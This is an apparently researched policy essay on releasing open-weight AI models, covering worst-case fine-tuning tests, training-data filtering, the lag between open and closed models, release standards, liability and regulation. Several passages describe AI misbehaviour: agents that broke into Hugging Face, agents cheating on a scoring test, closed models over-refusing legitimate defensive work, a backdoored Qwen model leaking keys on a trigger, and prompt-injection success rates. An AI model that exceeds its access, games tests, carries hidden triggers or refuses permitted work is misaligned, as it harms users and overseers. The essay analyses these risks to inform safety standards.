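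Competition is the benefit companies mention most. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that free access to expensive technology makes competition fairer. The savings can be large. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the bank Revolut's claim that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models.

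The defensive benefit is harder to judge. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked its work as a suspected attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. A closed developer could partly meet this need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply, and a small organisation might not get approval.

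Releasing a model's weights gives attackers the same model as everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered his position on 30 October after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes that month as when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, though he also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working". These events are weak evidence against open models in particular, because closed models find vulnerabilities too.

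Anthropic did not sign the July letter. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a developer should do when its model has such abilities, and whether it matters if another developer's model already has them.

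### Testing the model as an attacker might change it

A developer should measure a model's dangerous abilities before announcing a release date. It needs to test a version without refusals, because a model that refuses every question can look harmless. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one long-answer biology test because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the human experts on the same test.

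*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the best-documented study of its kind, describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing it. The team assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million who could substantially improve an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch. It then used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that almost never refused requests, and versions that were as capable in biology and hacking as it could make them.

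In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considers whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

To answer the first question, the team compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. Altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. It was also worse at hacking. On four other biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

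On the second question, altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing on the SecureBio tests. But on most of the internal tests, some open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

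The study is much better evidence than a refusal test, but its conclusion can go out of date. OpenAI measured what a well-funded attacker could do with the methods of 2025, and people will still have the weights when training methods are better and computing is cheaper. A standard could therefore require a margin between the altered model's score and the danger threshold, and require the developer to justify its size.

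Few other developers have done comparable work. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has described a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models, though it doesn't claim they are at the frontier. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that, before release, four outside organisations tested Inkling for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control.

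### Safeguards that resist modification

A developer could safely release more capable models if the models' safeguards survived further training. Most methods try to remove or block dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning by independent teams. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

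O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a filter first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used the same filter in the main phase, but in the final phase it ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

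Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subjects without harming their other abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after training.

But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether attackers would have much trouble finding suitable text.

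The benchmark also makes the result less certain. It uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of them correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. They drew the filter's keywords from documents that accompany the benchmark, so the filter may work better on the benchmark than against a real attacker. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

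OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed harmful biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved that data, and found no clear difference in biology. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because half the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from. Large models may also need fewer examples than small ones, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

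Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a useful model for most customers, but the knowledge a model needs to find and fix security flaws also helps it exploit them. Hacking has been the main concern about open models in 2026, so filtering, the most promising safeguard, may be least useful against the risk developers need to address soonest.

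Researchers are still looking for better defences. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores exposing the model to more simulated attacks during training. A release standard should give the developer no credit for such a method until independent attackers have tried and failed to defeat it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of a release depends partly on what people can already get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier leading models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The open models trailed by four months on average, if an open model counts as having caught up once the earlier model is no longer significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher.

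The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Four months is therefore probably near the low end.

UK AISI measured hacking ability separately in July. It gave models 70 narrow tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the gap keeps shrinking.

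An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still score much lower than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model had reached 60 by then.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
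| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2's general ability | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### A four-month lag and a rule for closed models

Suppose an industry body requires safeguards to stop models from giving serious help with hacking, but only closed developers belong to it. On 1 January, a member releases the first model that can give such help, with filters and monitoring in place. If the average lag between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model with the same ability appears around 1 May, and anyone can run it without filters or monitoring. The rule has kept the ability behind safeguards for four months. If the member takes thirty days to close a jailbreak, users can get around the safeguards for a quarter of that time.

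Now suppose the rule also delays each closed model by thirty days for testing. The closed model comes out on 31 January, but the open one may still arrive on 1 May, so the public lead shrinks to three months. A delay of four months would remove it. (The real effect would be smaller if the open developer trains on the closed model's outputs, because the delay would then slow both.)

Such a rule can still do some good, since it covers the newest and most capable models. UK AISI also describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. But defenders also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. In such cases, defenders may have days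 instead of months to protect their systems.

After the four months, the safeguards on closed models mostly stop people who cannot or do not bother to switch. They still hinder legitimate users, as Hugging Face found. If publishing the weights exempts a model from the rule, a developer that dislikes the rule also has a reason to publish them.

A rule can also exclude open models unintentionally. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and American thresholds. That is about a quarter of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

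### When existing models justify another release

Developers often argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. This marginal-risk argument is sometimes right. If people have widely copied a model that has the same dangerous abilities and is just as cheap and easy to use, withholding the new one protects almost nobody and denies the public its benefits.

The argument starts to fail when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose a standard lets each developer publish a model that scores up to 4 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous biology, which is roughly how much altered gpt-oss improved on R1 in the SecureBio tests. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so five releases could add 20 points even though no developer added more than 4.

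The baseline can move quickly. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat it in a joint British and American evaluation. By October, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. The tests differ, so the results do not give a cumulative gain, but a developer comparing its model with the best open one would have had a more permissive baseline in October than in June.

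The comparison can also leave out cost. UK AISI compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker could run about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money. A new open model could therefore increase the number of attacks if it is much cheaper than the old ones, even if it is no more capable. Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, easy customisation and ability to handle images and sound made harmful abilities easier to use.

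Developers also have to test their own model and its rivals under the same conditions. OpenAI altered gpt-oss to make it more dangerous but didn't do the same to the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. This error favours caution because it overstates the added risk of release, whereas comparing an unaltered model with altered rivals would understate it. Closed models are also a poor baseline because their users face monitoring and bans.

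Some developers argue instead that a competitor will soon release something similar anyway. This argument is weaker because the competitor has not released it yet. Even if the prediction is right, publishing now gives attackers the ability several months earlier and leaves defenders with that much less time to prepare. If every developer reasons this way, one of them can end up releasing a model that none wanted to release first, only because it expected another to do so.

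A standard could keep the useful part of the argument by combining two limits. It would compare each model with a fixed list of open models and set an absolute ceiling on dangerous capability. The standards body would update the list only after reviewing the harm those models had caused. OpenAI used a version of both limits for gpt-oss when it tested whether the model reached its High capability threshold and whether it advanced the frontier of open models.

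The ceiling becomes hard to defend once a developer outside the body publishes a model above it. Members would then give up business and public benefits for little extra safety. The body should probably be able to raise the ceiling in that case, but only through a public decision that explains why the outside model is an equivalent substitute.

### Choosing the form of release

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes that developers base openness on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Thinking Machines Lab similarly wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A standards body could turn this into a simple rule like the one below and apply it to the altered model's results.

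| Result for the altered model | Form of release |
|---|---|
| Clearly below the ceiling and no material increase in risk over the listed open models | Full release |
| Clearly below the ceiling but a material increase in risk | Staged release, with a date for deciding on the next stage |
| Above the ceiling or too close to tell | Hosted access, with a new review as defences improve |

In a staged release, the developer might first offer the model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and give vetted defenders access before everyone else. At each stage, the developer can see how people use the model and still change its plans. The stages have to be long enough for the developer to learn something, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that they also need to move quickly, or the lessons will be out of date.

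Moonshot released Kimi K3 in stages, offering it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests done between those dates. The model helped develop exploits without resistance, according to The Decoder, though it was well behind the leading American models. Eleven days was enough for a preliminary assessment, but Moonshot had already announced when it would publish the weights, so the results could more easily warn defenders than change the decision. A standard could require developers to wait for test results before setting a date.

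Engineers have also proposed ways to give people part of a model, but none is ready to replace an ordinary hosted service for frontier models. The developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but this slows every answer, and researchers don't know how easily attackers could reconstruct a large model's missing layers. Special hardware could restrict where a model runs, but small developers may not be able to afford it. Users could also run an encrypted model that depends on the developer to encrypt each input. Casper and colleagues report that existing encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

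### Documents, licences and hosting platforms

If the developer decides to publish, it should first write down the evidence for the decision. Casper and colleagues found that technical reports for most frontier open-weight models do not include tests of altered versions, and that many developers leave out how much data they filtered. A useful release file would contain:

- the results for both the released and the altered model, with the attacker's assumed budget
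- the open models used for comparison, and whether the developer altered them too
- what the developer filtered from the training data, and how it checked that the filter worked
- who tested the model from outside, for how long and with what access
- who approved the release, and what they thought could go wrong

The developer would publish most of this and give the sensitive parts to the body. A later reviewer could then tell whether the developer ignored a warning or faced a risk nobody had foreseen.

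The developer next chooses a licence. Epoch AI sorts open-weight licences into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial, and the same developer may use different ones. Moonshot, for example, restricted the use of Kimi K2 Thinking but not of Kimi K2.6. A licence won't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights, but it can bind companies with something to lose. It could require them to pass on the safety documents when they publish a modified version, and to report serious misuse. However, a model with use restrictions no longer counts as open-source in the strict sense.

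Developers need a separate agreement with the platforms that distribute the model. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face struggle to reliably find and remove models that break their rules, because they host so many models and testing altered ones takes a lot of computing. The agreement could specify who checks popular modified versions, how quickly the platform removes one built for abuse, and whom it notifies. Removal makes a model harder to find, but copies will remain.

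Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can filter requests, monitor for misuse and ban accounts, much as closed developers do. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people will use these services instead of their own machines. A standard requiring hosting companies to take these steps would not stop attackers with the hardware to run the models themselves, but it would cover many ordinary users without restricting the weights.

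### Watching the model after release

After release, the developer should look for evidence that its decision was wrong, such as a modified version with new abilities, a cheaper way to run the model, or a real attack that used the model. The developer can't recall the weights, but it can warn defenders, ask platforms to remove dangerous versions, and hold back the next model.

To track a model after its release, somebody has to recognise it even when others have changed and renamed it. Developers can build a watermark into the weights, but it is difficult to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models statistically to see whether one descends from the other. This requires access to both sets of weights, so it will miss a copy on a criminal's private computer.

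Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from filtering data in many languages to evaluating thousands of models at once. Tracking how people use open models matters especially for the argument that a new release adds little marginal risk. If nobody knows how people use the models already in circulation, a developer can't show that those models have been safe, even if it can show that its new model is no more capable.

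## Applying common rules to open-weight developers

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each open-weight developer decides for itself when to publish a model, with no shared standards. In July 2026 many of the companies that build or use these models began to organise. They have mostly argued against restrictions and built security tools, and have not yet written conditions for releasing a model.

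### The July letter

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared in late July with 25 signatories, who urged Washington to support open-weight models and not to restrict them. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, reported the first endorsements on 24 July. According to *Open-Weight AI Security* (2026), a post on the blog of the vendor Propelex, the number of signatories passed 200 within a week, and OpenAI and Google eventually joined. Signing an appeal to the government requires little of a company, and OpenAI and Google could do it while keeping their best models closed.

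Anthropic, which supports open-weight models only if they lack dangerous capabilities, refused to sign. Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, has since gone further, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews reports. His claim counts against every open-weight release, including the many that Anthropic's condition would allow. Both sides also have money at stake, since cheap open models take customers from Anthropic and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them.

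### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, a few days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026) reports 27 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists about 120 and calls them all inaugural partners. A few, such as Mistral, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab, develop their own general-purpose models. Most sell software, security or cloud services, or are large customers like Visa and Uber.

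Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance, according to Tech.eu, although Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Nvidia's list also includes no leading Chinese model developer, even though Nvidia justifies the alliance by pointing out that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the break-in.

The alliance's stated purpose is to give defenders open tools that they can inspect and run themselves, and members have contributed several. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format that stores weights without allowing hidden code to run when someone opens the file. Microsoft's MDASH uses a group of AI agents to find software bugs and prove that attackers could exploit them. Nvidia has published a research framework that makes it easier to test and audit agents. The alliance also has a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which, judging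 by its name, lets members share what they learn about weaknesses in AI systems.

These tools could help a developer follow a safety rule, but the alliance has no known rule requiring members to use them. Nvidia's founding statement calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse, but proposes none. It is more specific about government policy, opposing "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws. Critics who suspect that industries organise to forestall legislation could reasonably cite his remark as evidence.

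In September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages many open-source software projects. The foundation is a more neutral host and now decides who can join. Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval and that the alliance might not want certain companies or organisations. Screening can keep out hostile applicants, but it doesn't control how members behave later. Asked whether rivals would really share information, Weatherford conceded that commercial interests would always make some companies hesitate, but he pointed to the number of participants as a sign of commitment.

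Nvidia will still have a lot of influence. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the company that started the alliance would also own the best-known site for distributing open-weight models. Nvidia could then require developers to sign their files or document their changes before the site lists their models. It could also favour its own models, and that is a good reason for the Linux Foundation to write any such requirement.

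### Model Risk Bench

Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that Nvidia released on 1 December 2026, is the closest thing the alliance has to a common standard. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nvidia built it with Microsoft and other alliance members, and that anyone can download it from GitHub. A user would normally work through its three main parts in order.

The first part is a taxonomy, a shared list of risks. Microsoft and Nvidia had set it out in a white paper announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The taxonomy sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. If two companies use the same list, they can at least tell whether they have tested for the same problem.

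The second part is a suite of evaluations. IT之家's *告别手敲代码！英伟达高管预言：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的“工业革命* reports that it includes more than 65 contributions on managing and evaluating risk across the five categories. Cisco supplied models and tools for checking code security, monitoring agents' tool use, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin, according to IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built the taxonomy into a public safety index that compares open-weight and closed models.

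The third part is targeted post-training. After the evaluations find a weakness, the developer trains the model further on examples of that weakness and runs the evaluations again. For instance, a bank whose chatbot reveals account details could train it on similar requests, then check whether the leaks have stopped. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is developing monitors with Nvidia to detect harmful intent inside a model. With these monitors, a company could intervene more precisely than by making the model refuse.

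Further training can also make a model refuse too much, so Artificial Analysis tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. *Fortress*, an earlier benchmark from Scale AI, one of the contributors, also tests both. It pairs each of its more than 1,000 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject, and scores the model separately for answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

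A change of only a few points in the second score can matter a lot. Suppose post-training cuts the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 20% to 5%, but raises the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 2% to 12%. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, the model answers 150 fewer harmful requests and refuses about 100,000 more legitimate ones. Some companies would accept that tradeoff for a chatbot that handles medical records, but Hugging Face's investigators, whom closed models had blocked, probably would not.

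Because the tools are public, a developer can also train a model on the test questions. An outside body would therefore need some secret questions of its own before relying on the scores.

Independent results suggest that open-weight developers need something like this suite. In early December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, when the attacker had up to 15 attempts, 94.3% of these attacks succeeded against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

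Closed weights do not guarantee good behaviour. On a test of whether agents cheat to get a better score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. Much of the difference seems to come from how much work a developer puts into safety, which a common standard could change.

#### What the suite leaves out

Model Risk Bench mainly addresses the concerns of companies that want to use a model. None of its five categories is specifically about biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or AI that speeds up its own development. Some of the content or cybersecurity tests may touch on these dangers, but testing whether a model will answer a question about viruses is much less demanding than measuring how much it could help a novice make one. The closed laboratories' safety frameworks concentrate on the second kind of test.

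The suite also has no threshold above which a developer should keep the weights private, such as the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. A developer could fix every weakness that Model Risk Bench finds and still publish a model that fails OpenAI's test, because an attacker can undo the fixes with further training.

Nvidia had a separate document for frontier risks by August 2025. In it, the company said that it was not then developing frontier models, but that its existing procedures could identify dangerous abilities as they emerged. In its December announcement, Nvidia advertises "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks for Nemotron 4 Super, an open model due in early 2027. The phrase may be only marketing, but a standards body could reasonably ask Nvidia to test the model for catastrophic risks before publishing the weights.

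### How existing and planned rules treat open models

#### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The Act does not require publication of the training data or code, so its definition of open source is looser than the strict one. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly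 users, so those models do not qualify under the guidelines.

The exemption ends at the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, above which open and closed providers have the same duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it. This power could become important for efficient open models such as Kimi K2.5.

A company that adapts an open model needs to know the model's limits and weaknesses, but for models below the threshold, the exemption means the provider does not have to disclose them. Legislators presumably thought that anyone with the weights could discover them, but it is hard to learn from the weights alone what a model was trained on.

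#### The American framework and SAFA

In August 2026 US officials reportedly decided to bring advanced open models into the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order set up. Officials could then test a model before its weights are released, but the developer can refuse to take part, or release the weights despite a bad result. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give American intelligence agencies an unreleased model. CAISI can test Chinese weights once they are public, but by then it can only warn people.

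SAFA may leave the gap open. As reported in September, its first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta and many open-model developers. That would spare small developers the expense of tests designed for much larger companies, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write the first rules without the excluded developers. If SAFA later extends those rules to open models, they may depend on steps that open-model developers cannot take, such as withdrawing a model or watching for misuse. Hassabis had wanted representatives of open-source developers on his proposed body's board. SAFA could give them seats from the start, even while its tests cover only closed models.

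#### A ban on government devices

A proposed federal ban would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices. The ban is based on origin, so it would apply even to models that passed every safety test. This is somewhat reasonable, because tests may miss a hidden weakness that a developer added deliberately.

The drafters would still have to decide what counts as a Chinese model, including whether the ban applies when an American company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and sells it under a new name. A ban limited to devices might also miss a model that an official uses through a contractor's website. A ban on derived models would be stricter, but to comply, agencies would need reliable records of which models each one was built from, and many models have no such record.

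### Dividing duties when a modified model causes harm

With open weights, four parties may share the control that a closed developer usually keeps: the developer, a modifier who changes the model, a host who distributes or runs it, and a deployer who offers it to users. The AI Alliance, commenting on draft US guidance about misuse of AI models, urged the standards agency NIST to consider this whole ecosystem and both open and closed models. This approach is right in principle, but a rule that makes everyone responsible can let each party blame the others.

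Suppose a developer publishes a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. A small firm then fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of medical text to improve its answers about medicines. The fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less likely to warn people about dangerous drug combinations. The firm uploads its version to a sharing site, a cloud company offers it as a service, and an online pharmacy uses that service for its customer chatbot. A customer asks whether two drugs are safe together, the chatbot says yes, and the customer ends up in hospital.

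This kind of accident is plausible. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The firm that modified the model could therefore have tested it on medical questions, found an improvement and seen no reason to worry.

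The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not help much here. The developer used 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. This is below the threshold for systemic risk, so with a suitable licence the developer is exempt from documenting the model for others. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, here 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The firm used about 1.8 × 10²⁰, roughly 11,000 times less. The guidelines catch expensive changes, but a cheap one can be enough to damage the safeguards. (Other laws, on medical devices for example, might still apply to the pharmacy.)

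An industry standard could fill some of this gap by giving each party duties that match what it controls:

| Party | What it controls | What a standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights | Sign the files, publish known weaknesses, and supply safety tests that others can rerun |
| Modifier | The changes | Name the original model, record the changes, and rerun the safety tests |
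| Host | Access to the modified model | Check for the signature and test record, remove faulty versions, and warn users |
| Deployer | The use, the data and the model's permissions | Test the model for the intended use, keep logs, and send risky questions to a person |

After the accident, an investigator would put the customer's question to the original model. If it gives the right warning, the fault probably arose during fine-tuning. The investigator would then ask whether the modifier reran the safety tests, whether the host had a test record when it listed the model, and whether the pharmacy tried common drug combinations before launch. If the answer to each question is no, all three have some responsibility. The developer would share it only if it knew that fine-tuning easily removed the warnings and told nobody.

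A missed duty should count against a party only if carrying it out would probably have prevented the harm. If the developer forgot to sign its files, for example, that should not count against it, because it had nothing to do with this accident. Without such a rule, lawyers could use every missing document to assign a party some of the blame, and careful developers might stop publishing.

The customer should not have to work all this out before getting compensation. It seems fairest for the pharmacy to compensate the customer first and then recover the money from the companies that supplied the model. Its contract with the cloud company may allow that. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that the pharmacy might have had no such protection if it had run the model itself, and common open-source licences disclaim the developer's liability. A new EU product liability directive, which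 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, may give the customer another route to compensation. It covers software and treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Industry guidance tends to put most of the burden on the deployer. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that a business must ensure that the system it deploys is secure. Deployers know best how they will use a model, but they cannot find some of its faults, and the companies that give this advice are often further up the supply chain.

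Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The model worked normally until it received a trigger, then leaked a project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought that almost no software a typical company runs would detect the backdoor. For this reason, Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour, by using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. However, a signature cannot show that the published file was free of backdoors.

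A criminal might remove a model's safeguards to attack a hospital and run the model on a private computer. The criminal would ignore the standard, and there would be no separate host or deployer to follow it. Only the developer could have kept the model from the criminal, by not publishing it. Duties along the supply chain work for accidents and careless companies, but they cannot replace the limits on release discussed in the last section.

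### Chinese developers

Rules that bind only American companies would miss much of the open-weight market. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a recent year, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the newsletter siliconsandstudio. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and never use it. However, some of the most capable open models are also Chinese.

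In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices and support research on frontier risks. A research institute under China's industry ministry runs the alliance's secretariat, so the alliance is less independent of government than the Frontier Model Forum.

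Chinese developers do have common rules, and much of the Chinese text resembles what Western companies promised at the White House and in Seoul. But it lacks the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments, but by the end of 2025 it had apparently not published the safety framework they call for.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a more detailed Chinese model for such frameworks. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a developer should not cross. It covers risks including hacking, biological threats and loss of control, but companies do not have to adopt it. China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to control how people abroad use downloaded weights.

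A US body could still affect Chinese models indirectly. American cloud companies and model-sharing sites could ask for the same test record from every developer whose models they carry, and business customers could ask for it when they buy. Any developer that wants those customers would then have a reason to supply the record. This would work only if the body accepted tests from competent Chinese laboratories or paid for its own tests, because a rule that no Chinese developer could satisfy would amount to a ban.

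European law reaches further, since the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, that includes offering the weights for download. The Commission would have difficulty enforcing a fine against a company with no European office, but it could order the company to withdraw the model, and European hosts would probably have to stop offering it.

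Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Siliconsandstudio. Such limits would reduce the supply of new open weights abroad, but companies and attackers would keep the ones they already have. Foreign researchers would also lose the chance to test the newest Chinese models, so a standards body that wants to compare results with Chinese laboratories would do better to arrange this before any limits take effect.

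## Auditing compliance

A cloud company that asks a developer for a test record has to take it on trust unless someone independent has checked it. An outsider can test a model, audit a company's conduct or certify the company, and each shows something different. Suppose a developer has promised to meet the earlier thirty-day deadline for closing dangerous jailbreaks.

Testing shows how one version of a model behaved on a set of tasks. An outside team might try 500 known jailbreaks on the current model and find that none works, but it would not learn how long the company took to fix them and might not learn much about new ones. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

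An audit shows whether a company did what it promised. If the company promised to fix jailbreaks within thirty days, the auditor compares the date of each jailbreak report with the date of the fix. The company can pass and still have a dangerous model, because the promise does not limit how many jailbreaks there are.

A certificate states that a company meets a standard, so others, such as a hospital choosing a supplier, can rely on the result without reading the evidence. But the certificate usually leaves out the auditor's reservations, and the company may replace the model within weeks.

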